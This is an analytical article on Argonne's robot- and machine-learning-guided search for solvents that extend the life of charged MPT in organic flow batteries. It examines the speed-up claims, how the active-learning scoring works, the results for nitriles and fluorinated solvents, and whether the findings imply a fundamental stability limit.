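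Published half-lives often involve this kind of extrapolation. Zhang and colleagues report 365 hours, plus or minus 6, for their longest-lived dialkoxyarene, but they followed it for only about three days, during which about an eighth of the slow part would have decayed. The 6-hour margin reflects how closely the points follow the fitted curve, and the decay could still depart from that curve later. For two other compounds, the half-life in the main table doesn't match the one in the supporting data. The table lists 19.5 hours for the compound with two benzyl groups, but the fitted curve gives 10.4. Either the chemists used a different run for the table or someone miscopied a number.

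### Six thousand experiments in five months

Five to eight years is 60 to 96 months, so finishing in five months would be a speed-up of 12 to 19 times. The announcement does not show how the team arrived at the estimate.

Robertson told Canter that the team ran more than 6,000 "kinetic experiments" on 188 solvents, or about 32 for each solvent. An experiment here probably means one well, followed over time until it yields a rate. If so, the 32 wells would include repeats, different concentrations, and mixtures with and without salt. The total may also include wells with only the baseline solvent. The number of wells varied widely between solvents, because those that failed the dilute test needed no further wells.

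On this reading, 6,000 experiments would fit on sixteen full plates. Over five months, two plate readers could spend about nineteen days on each plate. In that time, a solution with a half-life of 500 hours loses nearly half its colour, which is enough for a good measurement. The team probably ran more plates, some of them partly empty or run for less time, since each round of results influenced what to test next. Either way, the team may have spent much of the five months waiting for colours to fade.

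The estimate for traditional work implies 750 to 1,200 experiments a year, or three to five per working day. That is a reasonable pace for a chemist who prepares each sample by hand and measures it in its own glass cell. But a chemist with the same plates and readers, and a hand-held pipette that fills several wells at once, could probably fill sixteen plates in weeks, not years, though working through glovebox gloves would be tedious and open to mistakes. Most of the speed-up therefore seems to come from running hundreds of small samples side by side. The robot saves labour and makes the samples more uniform.

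The five months may also leave out the time spent building the laboratory, rehearsing the procedures and finding the reaction mechanism by NMR. It is unclear from the announcement whether the figure includes them. Many later projects can reuse the equipment and software, so leaving out the time spent setting them up is fair when estimating how long the next study would take, but less fair when measuring how long this one took.

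Argonne's feature on the RAPID laboratories puts the potential acceleration at tens to hundreds of times, but answers "Not yet" to the question of whether the whole system works faster than a human scientist. Both statements can be true if the first is about running experiments and the second is about the full cycle of planning, measuring and deciding what to do next. The flow-battery study is an example of the first.

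The number of experiments is also a poor guide to how independent the measurements are. If errors were random, averaging 32 wells would give a rate nearly six times as precise as one from a single well. But wells on one plate share a batch of charged MPT and a temperature, and all the wells for one solvent may share a bottle. If that bottle is contaminated, all 32 results will be wrong in the same way. The 188 solvents are a better measure of how widely the team searched than the 6,000 experiments.

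Machine learning also reduced the work by letting the team leave most of the 540 candidate solvents untested. Testing all of them, at 32 experiments each, would have required about 17,000 experiments and taken the robots more than fourteen months at the same pace.

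## How machine learning chose the solvents to test

### Where the 540 candidates came from

Chemists drew up the list of candidates before using any model. Canter reports that most of the solvents came from an electrolyte database and the rest from solvent handbooks. Argonne National Laboratory also mentions industrial solvent lists and commercial catalogues. Each solvent had to be on sale in adequate purity. The chemists also looked at functional groups, the parts of a molecule that largely determine how it reacts, and left out solvents that seemed unlikely to tolerate charged MPT.

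The researchers excluded amines, which are nitrogen compounds that give up electrons easily, and halogenated solvents, citing likely reactivity and environmental concerns. Many of the remaining candidates contained fluorine, which is a halogen, so the second exclusion presumably covered only chlorine, bromine and iodine. Chemists often study radical cations in dichloromethane, a chlorinated solvent, because it reacts with them slowly. Battery makers have good reasons to avoid dichloromethane, but it would have been a useful comparison in a study of how stable a charged molecule can get.

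The final list had just over 540 molecules in at least eleven classes, including ethers, carbonates and compounds of sulfur, boron and phosphorus. It was limited to solvents that a laboratory can buy, so the search could not have found the ideal solvent if nobody sells it.

### Tested solvents and predicted ones

The robots tested 188 of the 540 candidates, or about 35%, with charged MPT. The highlights at the top of Canter's article wrongly describe all 540 as "tested", but Robertson gives the figure as 188 in the article itself. Argonne National Laboratory writes that the team could "characterize" 540 solvents by sampling a third of them. For the other 352, this can only mean that a model predicted their behaviour from measurements on the solvents that were tested.

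Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues (2024) reported interim results partway through the search in *Data-Driven Acceleration of Battery Reactivity Models from Molecules to Discovery*. They had tested 20% of the list in more than 2,500 experiments, under about 300 sets of conditions. These numbers would fit about 100 solvents at three concentrations each, with eight or nine wells per concentration. The models then predicted that several solvents would be stable, and the team tested those predictions by experiment. This is the most direct test of the predictions that the team has described. The abstract doesn't give the exact number of solvents chosen or the difference between predicted and measured rates.

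### How active learning works

In active learning, a model uses the results so far to choose the next experiments. The first step is to describe each molecule as a row of numbers, which chemists call descriptors. Simple ones are the molecule's mass and its numbers of hydrogen and fluorine atoms. For acetonitrile these are 41, 3 and 0, and for propylene carbonate 102, 6 and 0. Others, such as the charge on a particular atom or the strength of the weakest bond, come from quantum-chemical calculations.

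The next step is to fit a model that relates the descriptors to the measured lifetimes. Fitting the logarithm of the lifetime usually makes sense because lifetimes can range from minutes to weeks, and the longest would otherwise dominate the fit. Another reason is that the logarithm rises linearly with the energy barrier of the reaction.

A useful model also estimates how far off each prediction might be. One common type, a Gaussian process, assumes that molecules with similar descriptors have similar lifetimes, so its predictions are less certain for molecules that differ more from those already tested. Another approach is to train many models on different parts of the data and measure how much their predictions differ.

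The program then has to weigh promise against uncertainty. A simple rule gives each candidate a score:

score = μ + 2σ

Here μ is the predicted logarithm of the lifetime and σ is the uncertainty in that prediction. For example, if lifetimes are in hours and the logarithms are base ten, a prediction of 2.0 ± 0.1 for solvent A means about 100 hours, and 1.6 ± 0.5 for solvent B means about 40 hours. A scores 2.2 and B scores 2.6, so the robot tests B even though A has the longer predicted lifetime.

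The program chooses B because the goal is to find exceptional solvents. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that A lasts more than 200 hours is only about 0.1%, because 200 hours is three standard deviations above its prediction. For B the chance is about 8%. The result depends on the factor of 2 in the rule, which is a choice. With a factor of 1, both solvents would score 2.1, and with anything smaller the program would choose A. Raising the factor moves the search away from what already works and into unfamiliar chemistry.

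After the measurement, the program fits the model again. Suppose B's measured value is only 1.3, or 20 hours. That result also changes the prediction for any solvent that resembles B, such as solvent C in the table below. The model assumes a correlation of 0.8 between the two, so C's predicted value falls by 0.8 times the amount by which B fell short of its own prediction. C's uncertainty shrinks to √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6, times its earlier size. All the numbers are invented.

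| Solvent | Prediction before the test | Score | Prediction after B is measured | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 ± 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 ± 0.1 | 2.2 |
| B | 1.6 ± 0.5 | 2.6 | measured: 1.3 | – |
| C | 1.5 ± 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.26 ± 0.30 | 1.86 |

C had been second in line, but A is now next. The test lowered the model's estimate of C's chance of lasting more than 100 hours from 16% to below 1%. An active-learning search can thus reject a solvent that, like C, has never been tested.

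The method works only if the model is right about which molecules are alike. If the true correlation between B and C were 0.3, C would still have about an 11% chance of passing 100 hours, and dropping it would be premature.

A laboratory that fills whole plates must choose many tests at once. Taking the highest scores would put B and C in the same batch, but testing C adds little if B is also tested. One common remedy is to assume, after each pick, that the measurement matched the prediction exactly, and then recalculate the scores. After B is picked, C's μ stays at 1.5 but its σ falls to 0.3, which gives it a score of 2.1. A's score of 2.2 is now higher, so a batch of two would be B and A.

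### What the team has disclosed about its model

This does not show that Argonne used that rule. The 2024 abstract describes the method as "adaptive sampling" and the results as "metamodels", a loose term that often means statistical models used in place of expensive experiments. The abstract, the announcement and the team's 2026 account of building the laboratory all omit the algorithm, the descriptors and any error figure for the predictions. In the 2026 account, Robertson and colleagues refer readers to the 2025 journal article for details of the analysis.

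The missing error figures are the most important of these gaps, because everything known about the 352 untested solvents depends on them. If the model's typical error were 0.2 in the logarithm, a solvent with a predicted lifetime of 20 hours would be safe to discard. If the error were 0.7, about one in six such solvents would last more than 100 hours.

Related work offers some evidence that lifetimes are hard to predict. Zhang and colleagues tried to model their eleven dialkoxyarenes with more than 1,200 off-the-shelf descriptors. Two descriptors accounted for over 97% of the variation in oxidation potential. The half-life and the cycle life each needed five or six, which is far too many for eleven measurements, since a formula with that many descriptors can fit almost anything. The chemists then tried the easier task of sorting the molecules into those with half-lives above and below 30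 hours, but this also proved difficult.

Zhang and colleagues did better with 100 descriptors of their own, chosen to reflect the reactions they suspected. Three of these accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the half-life. A genetic algorithm found them by repeatedly combining and mutating sets of descriptors and keeping the sets that fitted best. This result also calls for caution because, with only eleven molecules, a few of the 161,700 possible sets of three descriptors are likely to fit well by luck. Zhang and colleagues did cross-validate the fit by testing it on molecules left out of the fitting, and they present the model mainly as a source of clues about the mechanism.

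Argonne's solvent search had two advantages over the work of Zhang and colleagues. It had many times more molecules to learn from, and they were ordinary neutral molecules, the kind for which chemists designed most standard descriptors, rather than radical cations. But the solvents came from at least eleven chemical classes, while the dialkoxyarenes differ only in two side groups, and a model generalizes less well from an ether to a boron compound than from one ether to another.

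Researchers at the University of Chicago ran into this problem with a model trained on a large collection of published electrolyte data. Its predictions of electrolyte quality were accurate for molecules that resembled those in the training data but poor for unfamiliar ones. An active-learning search can partly avoid this problem by testing unfamiliar molecules first. If Argonne's program did this, most of the 352 untested solvents should be closely related to tested ones. Knowing how the untested solvents are spread over the eleven classes would help to check this, but the team has not described it.

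Robertson and colleagues confirm that the dilute tests used acetonitrile for the rest of the mixture. These tests can hardly distinguish a good solvent from a very good one, and a model trained mostly on them has the same weakness. It could reasonably rule out hundreds of solvents as too reactive, but it would not reliably predict whether any of the remaining ones might be better than acetonitrile.

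### How much work the model saved

Robertson and colleagues say machine learning improved on a well-designed random trial by a factor of only two to three. They do not define the factor further, but it presumably means that random picking would have needed two to three times as many tests to find the same number of good solvents.

A factor of two is closer to the maximum than it sounds. On average, 188 random picks from a list of 540 would find 35% of the good solvents, so a model that found all of them in 188 tests would achieve a factor of only 2.9. A factor of two would mean that the model found about 70% of them.

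The factor fell as the search went on, and it is unclear at what stage the team calculated it. A factor of two to three after testing a fifth of the list would mean the robots had found 40% to 60% of the good solvents by then. If the factor had dropped below two by the end, the final share would be under 70%. Some good solvents may well remain among the 352, especially since the team was still finding promising ones when it stopped.

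Robertson and colleagues attribute the modest gain to the fact that changing a single atom can dramatically alter a molecule's properties. Adding fluorine to acetonitrile, for example, made it much less stable, although many of the best solvents contained fluorine. Such changes are hard to predict with any model that relies on similar molecules behaving alike.

The saving was still worthwhile because solvents were harder to obtain than wells, and the team didn't have to source or prepare the ones the model ruled out. The two plate readers could handle 768 samples a week, so at full capacity 6,000 experiments would have taken about eight weeks of the five months. Supplying the chemicals took longer. Robertson and colleagues count about 150 that they had to source and then degas (remove the dissolved air from) by hand, but they don't explain how this figure relates to the 188 solvents tested.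 Argonne's shared stock held fewer than half of the chemicals, so the team had to buy the rest, often from small vendors. They say the logistics of sourcing ultimately limited throughput.

This saving comes on top of the speed-up in Argonne's announcement, which leaves out the experiments that the model made unnecessary.

People also decided when to stop. The team ended the search when new finds had become too rare and laborious to justify continuing, which it describes as an economic decision. Robertson and colleagues compare this to prospecting for gold, where it is hardest to quit while the odd nugget still turns up. They add that researchers have written little about when an autonomous search should end. A program could apply a stopping rule, such as halting when no remaining candidate has more than a 1% chance of beating the best one so far.

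Machine learning therefore had a narrow but useful role. It chose solvents from a list that people had compiled, and robots tested them using a procedure that people had designed. An earlier attempt to use it to group the lines in NMR spectra proved too ambiguous to rely on. One of the 2026 account's eleven authors, the computer scientist Logan Ward, did the machine-learning analyses. Robertson and colleagues write that the digital component is "often the easiest part". They also warn that partial automation can create more unskilled labour, because somebody has to keep a fast machine supplied with chemicals and clean labware.

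### Other automated searches

In what is usually called a self-driving laboratory, robots carry out the experiments and a program picks each new round without waiting for a person. Argonne's search was partly self-driving. A robot mixed the samples, instruments measured them, and a model guided the choice of solvents, but chemists were still involved between that choice and the next plate. Argonne's feature on its autonomous laboratories describes the progress so far as "small steps".

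A closely related project measured a much smaller share of its candidates. In *An integrated high-throughput robotic platform and active learning approach for accelerated discovery*, Noh, Doan and colleagues (2024) looked for liquids that dissolve large amounts of a flow-battery molecule called 2,1,3-benzothiadiazole. The team, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Argonne, included Robertson. They measured fewer than 10% of more than 2,000 potential solvents and found several that dissolved over 6.2 moles per litre.

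The figures of less than 10% and 35% are not directly comparable because the two searches had different problems to solve. The solubility library included mixtures of two solvents. Two dozen solvents, combined in pairs at eight different ratios, give 2,208 candidates from only 24 bottles. Many of these candidates are similar, so measuring one reveals a lot about others. At Argonne, nearly every new candidate was a different molecule in a different bottle. Robertson and colleagues list the effort of such "non-combinatorial experimentation" among the main lessons of their project.

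The solubility project also relied on chemists to narrow the search. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2024) warns that even the most powerful AI system can fail when the search space is too large, unless experts in the field help to reduce it.

A University of Chicago group took this approach further. In a 2025 study that Paul Dailing describes, Peiyuan Ma, Ritesh Kumar and colleagues started with 58 data points and a virtual library of one million possible electrolytes for lithium metal batteries. They tested about ten electrolytes in each of seven rounds of active learning, less than 0.01% of the library in total, and found four new solvents that rival the best existing ones.

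The Chicago researchers built and cycled a battery with each electrolyte the model suggested. Kumar notes that a single data point can take weeks or months. Argonne's measurement was much quicker and could be repeated thousands of times, but the fading of one dye-like molecule in a plastic well is a less direct indicator of battery life.

The share of candidates skipped is a poor way to rank these searches. The Chicago group wanted a few good electrolytes, and once it had four, it didn't matter how many others were left in the library. Noh and colleagues were in the same position. Argonne's chemists also hoped to find good solvents, but their best-known claim is that hardly any exist, and the solvents they skipped matter a great deal to that claim. Testing 35% of the list is thorough for a search for good solvents, but the claim that they are rare still depends heavily on the model.

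More recent methods address some weaknesses in Argonne's approach. *Deep active learning and knowledge transfer for rapid discovery of lithium metal*, published in March 2026, presents a method for cases where a small change in the electrolyte causes a sudden jump in performance. It uses deep kernel learning, in which a neural network first rearranges the descriptors so that electrolytes that perform alike end up close together. A Gaussian process then predicts performance and estimates the uncertainty. After three rounds, the researchers had electrolytes that tripled the average lifetime of their lithium metal test cells. They then applied what the model had learned to ingredients outside the original search, using only a few extra measurements. A similar step might let the Argonne team extend its results to solvents outside the list of 540, though sudden jumps between eleven classes of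 molecule are probably harder to learn than jumps between recipes.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Autonomous Synthesis for Redox Flow Batteries* (2025) describes a loop that makes batches of compounds, analyses them and proposes the next experiments. Its decision algorithm can work with batches of varying size, which is useful when machines in the loop hold different numbers of samples. The loop is more autonomous than Argonne's solvent search because its robots make the samples that the program selects, whereas Argonne's robot could only dispense what a chemist had already bought and prepared.

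### Making everything at once

Some researchers would rather do without the loop. Northwestern University's *Megalibraries in pole position for autonomous discovery over self-driving labs* (2026) argues that creating and screening huge numbers of samples at the same time is faster and has higher throughput than using self-driving laboratories. A shorter notice from Northwestern Engineering, under the same title, puts the number of samples in the millions. The Northwestern team used this method to identify a new piezoelectric material, which converts pressure into voltage, and then engineered it to work at a chosen temperature.

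The case for measuring every sample is strong when a machine can make them all from a few ingredients and measure them quickly. Choosing experiments one batch at a time makes sense when experiments are expensive, but it is much less useful when a million cost little more than a thousand. Measuring everything also records the failures that active learning would have avoided, and those can help train a later model.

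Argonne's search already used part of this approach by running hundreds of wells side by side. Adopting all of it would have been difficult, because nobody can print 540 different solvents from a handful of ingredients. Larger plates would not have helped, since the plate readers already had spare capacity. A complete survey would have given the team a measured rate for every solvent on the list, including the 352 for which it had to rely on a model.

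## Which solvents lasted and which did not

Only three of the 188 solvents the robots tested clearly beat acetonitrile. Other solvents also did well, and Robertson told Canter that the best performers were mostly fluorinated.

### From 188 solvents to three

Argonne National Laboratory's announcement doesn't give the number of solvents that passed the dilute test or the range of decay rates, so it is unclear at which stage most of them were eliminated. By December 2024, Robertson and colleagues had confirmed several stable new solvents and planned to narrow them down further. Only three solvents in the whole search clearly beat acetonitrile, so most of the promising ones were probably good but not clearly better, a difference the dilute test could not have shown.

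Adding a liquid salt in the last stage may have narrowed the differences between solvents. Liquid salts usually contain large organic ions with many hydrogen atoms. Charged MPT could react with these ions as well as with the solvent, so the salt would limit how long the charge lasts even in a solvent that did not react with MPT. The announcement does not specify whether the three best solvents beat acetonitrile with the salt, without it, or both.

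Neither Canter nor Argonne ranks the eleven or more chemical classes. But the three best solvents are two carbonates and an anhydride, so none of the ethers, nitriles, or sulfur, boron or phosphorus compounds the team tested was clearly better than acetonitrile.

Ethers were likely to degrade because hydrogens on carbons next to an oxygen are easier to remove. In 1,2-dimethoxyethane, a common battery solvent, all ten hydrogens are in this position. The boron and phosphorus compounds differ from ordinary organic solvents mostly at the centre of the molecule. Trimethyl borate and trimethyl phosphate, two typical examples, each have three methyl groups attached through oxygen, so their nine hydrogens are in the same kind of position as those in an ether. This may be why Shkrob found that most solvents degraded in similar ways, a result he called "sobering".

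### The nitriles

A nitrile is a molecule with a carbon–nitrogen triple bond, which in the simplest nitriles is at the end of a carbon chain. Acetonitrile has the shortest chain. Because these simple nitriles differ only in chain length, comparing them shows the effect of adding carbons and hydrogens better than comparing different classes of solvent would.

Canter reports that most of the longer nitriles were unstable, and that only acetonitrile and n-butyronitrile, which has two more carbons, were stable for more than 500 hours. Canter does not define the figure, but it is presumably the half-life of charged MPT. A half-life of 500 hours, or about three weeks, is longer than the 365 hours Zhang and colleagues measured for their best dialkoxyarene, but still means losing 3.3% of the charge a day. The number would probably change with a different salt, since the negative ion strongly affected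 charged MEEPT.

The longer nitriles may have failed because each molecule has more hydrogens, but longer molecules also take up more room, so a litre contains fewer of them. The following figures come from the formulas and densities of the pure liquids.

| Nitrile | Carbons | Hydrogens per molecule | Moles of solvent per litre | Moles of hydrogen atoms per litre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acetonitrile | 2 | 3 | 19 | 57 |
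| Propionitrile | 3 | 5 | 14 | 70 |
| n-Butyronitrile | 4 | 7 | 11.5 | 80 |
| Valeronitrile | 5 | 9 | 9.6 | 86 |
| Hexanenitrile | 6 | 11 | 8.3 | 91 |

A litre of hexanenitrile has only 60% more hydrogen atoms than a litre of acetonitrile. If every hydrogen were equally easy to remove, the half-life would be less than 40% shorter in hexanenitrile, which is hardly enough to call a solvent unstable. The hydrogens in the longer chains must therefore be easier to remove, or something else in those liquids must be reacting.

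There are good reasons to expect some of valeronitrile's hydrogens to be easier to remove. Hydrogens in the middle of a carbon chain have bonds about 12 kilojoules per mole weaker than those at the end. If the energy barrier fell by half that difference, the reaction would be about ten times as fast. The carbon–nitrogen group also protects nearby bonds, but this effect weakens along the chain. In butyronitrile, the carbon farthest from the nitrogen is a methyl group at the end of the chain, with relatively strong bonds to its hydrogens. Valeronitrile is the first in the series to have a mid-chain carbon, with weaker bonds, at that distance from the nitrogen.

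This would explain why butyronitrile did better than the longer nitriles, but not why propionitrile isn't one of the two that passed 500 hours. Propionitrile has a shorter chain and fewer hydrogens, so it should last at least as long as butyronitrile. The team may not have tested it, since the model left out about two-thirds of the list. If the team did test it, the number and position of the hydrogens can't be the whole explanation.

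Contamination is one possible explanation, since some methods of making nitriles use ammonia and can leave traces of reactive amines. One amine molecule per 10,000 molecules of propionitrile would be enough to neutralise all the charged MPT in a solution of one millimole per litre. Contamination rarely makes a solvent look better than it is, so butyronitrile's good result is more informative than a bad result for any one other nitrile.

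### The three best solvents

Three solvents substantially outperformed acetonitrile. Canter describes them as two fluorinated carbonates and one fully fluorinated cyclic anhydride, but neither he nor Argonne names them.

A carbonate has a central carbon bonded to three oxygens, one by a double bond. The other two oxygens are each attached to a carbon group, and these groups are either separate or joined in a ring. Battery chemists already use fluorinated versions of both kinds. Fluoroethylene carbonate, a common additive in lithium-ion batteries, is a ring with three hydrogens and one fluorine. Bis(2,2,2-trifluoroethyl) carbonate has two separate groups, with a total of four hydrogens and six fluorines. A litre of it contains less than half as many hydrogen atoms as a litre of acetonitrile. Either compound could be among the three, but so could several others.

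In an anhydride, an oxygen atom links two carbons that each have a double bond to another oxygen. In a cyclic anhydride, the linking oxygen and the two carbons are part of a ring. "Fully fluorinated" means that fluorine has replaced every hydrogen, so hydrogen abstraction cannot occur. Tetrafluorosuccinic anhydride and hexafluoroglutaric anhydride are both fully fluorinated cyclic anhydrides.

Both accounts also omit the size of the advantage. Canter writes "substantially" and Argonne writes "significantly", and either word could mean a factor of two or ten. Doubling the half-life takes an increase of only 1.7 kilojoules per mole in the energy barrier, which is small compared with the energy of a chemical bond.

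The test may have limited how large an advantage the team could measure. Even the concentrated mixtures contained some acetonitrile if the charged MPT was dissolved in it when added to the wells. If acetonitrile made up a tenth of the liquid and the test solvent did not react at all, charged MPT would still react with the acetonitrile at about a tenth of the usual rate, so its half-life could be at most ten times as long as in acetonitrile alone. If acetonitrile made up a fifth, the limit would be five times. This matters most for the anhydride, the only one of the three without hydrogens.

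The liquid might also have kept its charge longer because the anhydride removed some of the impurities that would otherwise neutralise charged MPT. Anhydrides react readily with water, alcohols and amines, and fluorine makes them even more reactive. If so, the anhydride need not be a better solvent than acetonitrile to produce this result.

The dilute tests could help distinguish these explanations. At that concentration, a solvent that is merely unreactive should lengthen the half-life by only about 5%. If the anhydride lengthened it by 50%, the anhydride must have been removing something harmful. It would then be worth trying as an additive, regardless of how well it works as the main solvent.

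### Why fluorine helps some molecules and harms others

The three best solvents all contain fluorine, the one halogen the team seems to have allowed. This fits common usage, since chemists often use "halogenated solvents" to mean only those with chlorine, bromine or iodine.

Bond strength is a good reason to treat fluorine differently from the other halogens. Breaking the carbon–fluorine bond in fluoromethane takes about 460 kilojoules per mole, compared with about 440 for a carbon–hydrogen bond in methane. With chlorine in the same position the figure is about 350, with bromine 295 and with iodine 240. Fluorine therefore forms a slightly stronger bond than the hydrogen it replaces, while the other halogens form weaker ones. The team's environmental concerns give less reason to treat fluorine differently, because many fluorinated solvents are PFAS, a family of chemicals that persist in the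 environment.

Fluorine also affects the remaining hydrogens, and the effect depends on its position. A fluorine on a neighbouring carbon pulls electrons away and makes the hydrogens harder to remove. The carbon–hydrogen bonds in ethane have a strength of about 422 kilojoules per mole. Putting three fluorines on one carbon strengthens those on the other to about 446.

A single fluorine on the same carbon as the hydrogens can have the opposite effect. Fluoromethane's carbon–hydrogen bonds are about 15 kilojoules per mole weaker than methane's. Fluorine's spare pairs of electrons can help stabilise the unpaired electron left on the carbon when a hydrogen atom leaves. If the energy barrier fell by a third of those 15 kilojoules per mole, each remaining hydrogen would react about eight times as fast.

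This may explain why adding fluorine to acetonitrile greatly reduced its stability. Acetonitrile's three hydrogens are all on one carbon, so a fluorine that replaces one of them is beside the other two. Replacing all three would avoid the problem, but trifluoroacetonitrile is a gas at room temperature, so a robot that dispenses liquids can't use it. If the chemists only replaced hydrogens and did not lengthen the chain, any liquid version they tested must have kept at least one hydrogen beside a fluorine. Canter doesn't identify the compound, and impurities could also have contributed.

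The result for fluorinated acetonitrile also counts against a simpler theory, that a solvent lasts longer if it is harder to oxidise. Robertson told Canter that some of the best solvents are already used in lithium-ion and high-voltage alkali-ion batteries because they resist oxidation. But fluorine should make acetonitrile harder to oxidise, and the fluorinated version did worse. Acetonitrile already resists losing an electron to charged MPT by more than 2 V, so extra resistance brings little benefit if it comes with a weaker bond.

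Carbonates have more positions where fluorine can help. In bis(2,2,2-trifluoroethyl) carbonate, all six fluorines are on carbons next to those carrying hydrogens, which should strengthen the carbon-hydrogen bonds. Fluoroethylene carbonate has one hydrogen on the same carbon as its fluorine and two on the neighboring carbon, so the fluorine should weaken the first hydrogen's bond and strengthen the other two. If fluoroethylene carbonate turned out to be one of the three best solvents, fluorine's position would probably matter less than this explanation suggests.

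Fluorine can also improve a redoxmer. *Fluorination Enables Simultaneous Improvements of a Dialkoxybenzene-Based Redoxmer* describes ANL-C46, a dialkoxyarene with three fluorines at the end of each of its two short side groups. Its oxidation potential is about 0.41 V higher than that of the version without fluorine. ANL-C46 was also 1.6 times as stable and cycled four times as well, although a higher potential would normally be expected to shorten the life of the charged form.

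Fluorine probably helps the redoxmer for a different reason than it helps solvents. Charged dialkoxyarenes can break down by losing a side group as a positive fragment, which is how Zhang and colleagues explain the short lives of their benzyl compounds. Fluorine pulls electrons away from such a fragment and makes it much less likely to form. It also makes the redoxmer a stronger oxidant, which should make it react faster with the solvent, but the redoxmer is less likely to break down by itself.

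### How general the pattern is

Robertson told Canter that the most stable solvents were small, often fluorinated, and had few sites for hydrogen abstraction. The last feature is the most clearly connected to the chemistry, though judging by the nitriles, the strength of the bonds to hydrogen seems to matter more than their number.

Small size probably matters mainly because small molecules tend to have few hydrogens. Small size can't be essential, since tetrafluorosuccinic anhydride, one of the lighter molecules that fit the description of the third solvent, has more than four times the mass of acetonitrile. Adding fluorine makes a molecule much heavier without adding hydrogens. A chemist looking for new solvents would do better to count and compare the exposed carbon–hydrogen bonds than to sort candidates by molecular mass.

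The importance of fluorine is harder to judge without knowing how many fluorinated solvents failed. If, for example, 12 of the 20 best solvents contained fluorine and 60 of the 188 tested were fluorinated, 20% of the fluorinated solvents would have reached the top 20, compared with about 6% of the rest, and fluorine would look like a real advantage. If 110 were fluorinated, the rates would be about 11% and 10%. The search method makes this second case more plausible than it would be in a random sample, because the model would tend to select more fluorinated solvents after a few had done well.

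## Whether the results show a fundamental limit

The evidence for a fundamental limit is that charged MPT breaks up solvent molecules and loses its charge in the process, that most solvents react in a similar way, and that only three of the 188 solvents the robots tested clearly beat acetonitrile, the usual choice. If nearly every solvent reacts, and hardly any reacts more slowly than acetonitrile, a charged molecule that lasts for many years may be out of reach. In its announcement, Argonne National Laboratory writes that extremely long-lasting charged molecules "may be an unrealistic goal". Elsewhere in the announcement, it makes the stronger claim that a fundamental barrier limits the stability of organic flow batteries as a whole.

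The search alone would be weak evidence of a fundamental limit. If all the samples had shared a contaminant, perhaps from the charged MPT or the salt, it would have cut every long lifetime to about the same length. But the NMR work showed that MPT was breaking up the solvent itself, and a shared contaminant would also have limited the three solvents that did better than acetonitrile. The mechanism explains where the charge goes but not how slow the reaction can get, which only measurements in many solvents could show.

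### How far 500 hours is from ten years

Grid storage needs years of stable operation, so a demanding target would be a charged liquid that stands in its tank for ten years and keeps 80% of its charge. Suppose that the 500 hours Canter gives for acetonitrile is the half-life of charged MPT, and that the decay is exponential. Ten years is 87,600 hours, so the half-life would have to be:

*t*½ = 87,600 × ln 2 / ln(1/0.8) ≈ 272,000 hours

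That is 31 years, or about 540 times as long as 500 hours. Slowing a reaction by this factor requires raising its energy barrier by *RT* ln 540, where *R* is the gas constant and *T* the absolute temperature. At room temperature *RT* is 2.48 kilojoules per mole, so the barrier must be about 16 kilojoules per mole higher.

The gap in lifetime is huge, but closing it would require raising the energy barrier by only 16 kilojoules per mole, about 4% of the strength of a typical carbon–hydrogen bond. Replacing the three hydrogens on one carbon of ethane with fluorines strengthens the carbon–hydrogen bonds on the other carbon by 24 kilojoules per mole. If two-thirds of such an increase carried over to the barrier, it would close the gap. The energy required therefore doesn't rule out a solvent that meets the target, and evidence against one has to come from experiments.

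Canter describes the stability as "in excess of 500 hours", so the true half-life may be longer than the calculation assumes, and the gap smaller. The calculation also assumes that the reaction with the solvent is the only one that matters and that the tank stays at room temperature. With a barrier of 120 kilojoules per mole, a tank at 35 °C would lose its charge nearly five times as fast as one at 25 °C.

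Other charged molecules have different half-lives to begin with. The longest-lived in the table is the one Fang and colleagues developed from Wurster's blue, the first organic radical ion that chemists identified. All the half-lives are for molecules in acetonitrile, with or without added salt.

| Charged molecule | Half-life (hours) | Increase needed for the ten-year target | Extra barrier (kilojoules per mole) |
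|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorinated dialkoxyarene ANL-C46 | 276 | 990 times | 17 |
| Best of the eleven dialkoxyarenes | 365 | 750 times | 16 |
| MPT, if 500 hours is its half-life | 500 | 540 times | 16 |
| MEEPT with TFSI, from the seven-week test | 3,650 | 75 times | 11 |
| Redesigned Wurster's blue | 3,882 | 70 times | 11 |

The MEEPT figure is important because MEEPT is so similar to MPT. It shows that 500 hours is not an upper limit for phenothiazines in acetonitrile. A charged molecule can't last longer than its fastest reaction allows, so if the seven-week decay was exponential, the reaction between charged MEEPT and acetonitrile must have a half-life of at least 3,650 hours. Either the other negative ions sped up this reaction, or the faster decay with them had some other cause.

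Ten years of uninterrupted storage is also an unusual requirement for a battery. Suppose instead that the battery cycles daily and half of its catholyte molecules are charged on average. With a half-life of 500 hours, a charged liquid that stands for twelve hours loses less than 2% of its charge, which many operators could accept. Over ten years, however, each molecule would lose its charge to the solvent about 61 times. If each loss has a probability *p* of destroying the molecule, the share that survives is about e^(−61*p*). Keeping 80% of the molecules would then require *p* to be below 0.4%, or about one in 270.

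The only available evidence for *p* comes from the aged MEEPT solution with tetrafluoroborate, in which Kaur and colleagues found about 10% decomposition after 88% of the colour had gone. That makes *p* roughly one in nine. At this rate, a battery with a 500-hour half-life would lose a fifth of its redoxmer in about four months. For the same loss to take ten years, the half-life would have to be 30 times as long, around 15,000 hours, which would require raising the energy barrier by about 8 kilojoules per mole.

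A half-life of 500 hours could be adequate or far too short, depending on how often the redoxmer survives. The sulfonium ions that form in the slow reaction only sometimes turn back into MPT. For a working battery, the share that turns back is at least as important as the half-life, but neither Argonne's announcement nor Canter's article gives it.

### From one molecule to a whole class

The limit could apply to charged MPT, to all phenothiazines, or to every organic redoxmer in every organic solvent. The evidence is strongest for MPT, the only redoxmer the team tested. Even for MPT, the limit is only probable, since an untested solvent could have a much higher barrier.

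An invented example illustrates those odds. Suppose the logarithms of the half-lives in different solvents follow a normal distribution, and 2% of solvents beat acetonitrile, close to the share in Argonne's tests. If one standard deviation is a factor of 10 in half-life, about one solvent in a million would be 540 times as good as acetonitrile. If it is a factor of 30, about one in 20,000 would be. Either way, a list of 540 would be unlikely to include one.

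The real distribution may well have a different shape. The few solvents without hydrogen, such as the fully fluorinated anhydride that outperformed acetonitrile, could form a small separate group with much longer lifetimes that a distribution based on ordinary solvents would not predict. Argonne's result makes a ten-year solvent for MPT unlikely, particularly among common solvents, but does not rule one out.

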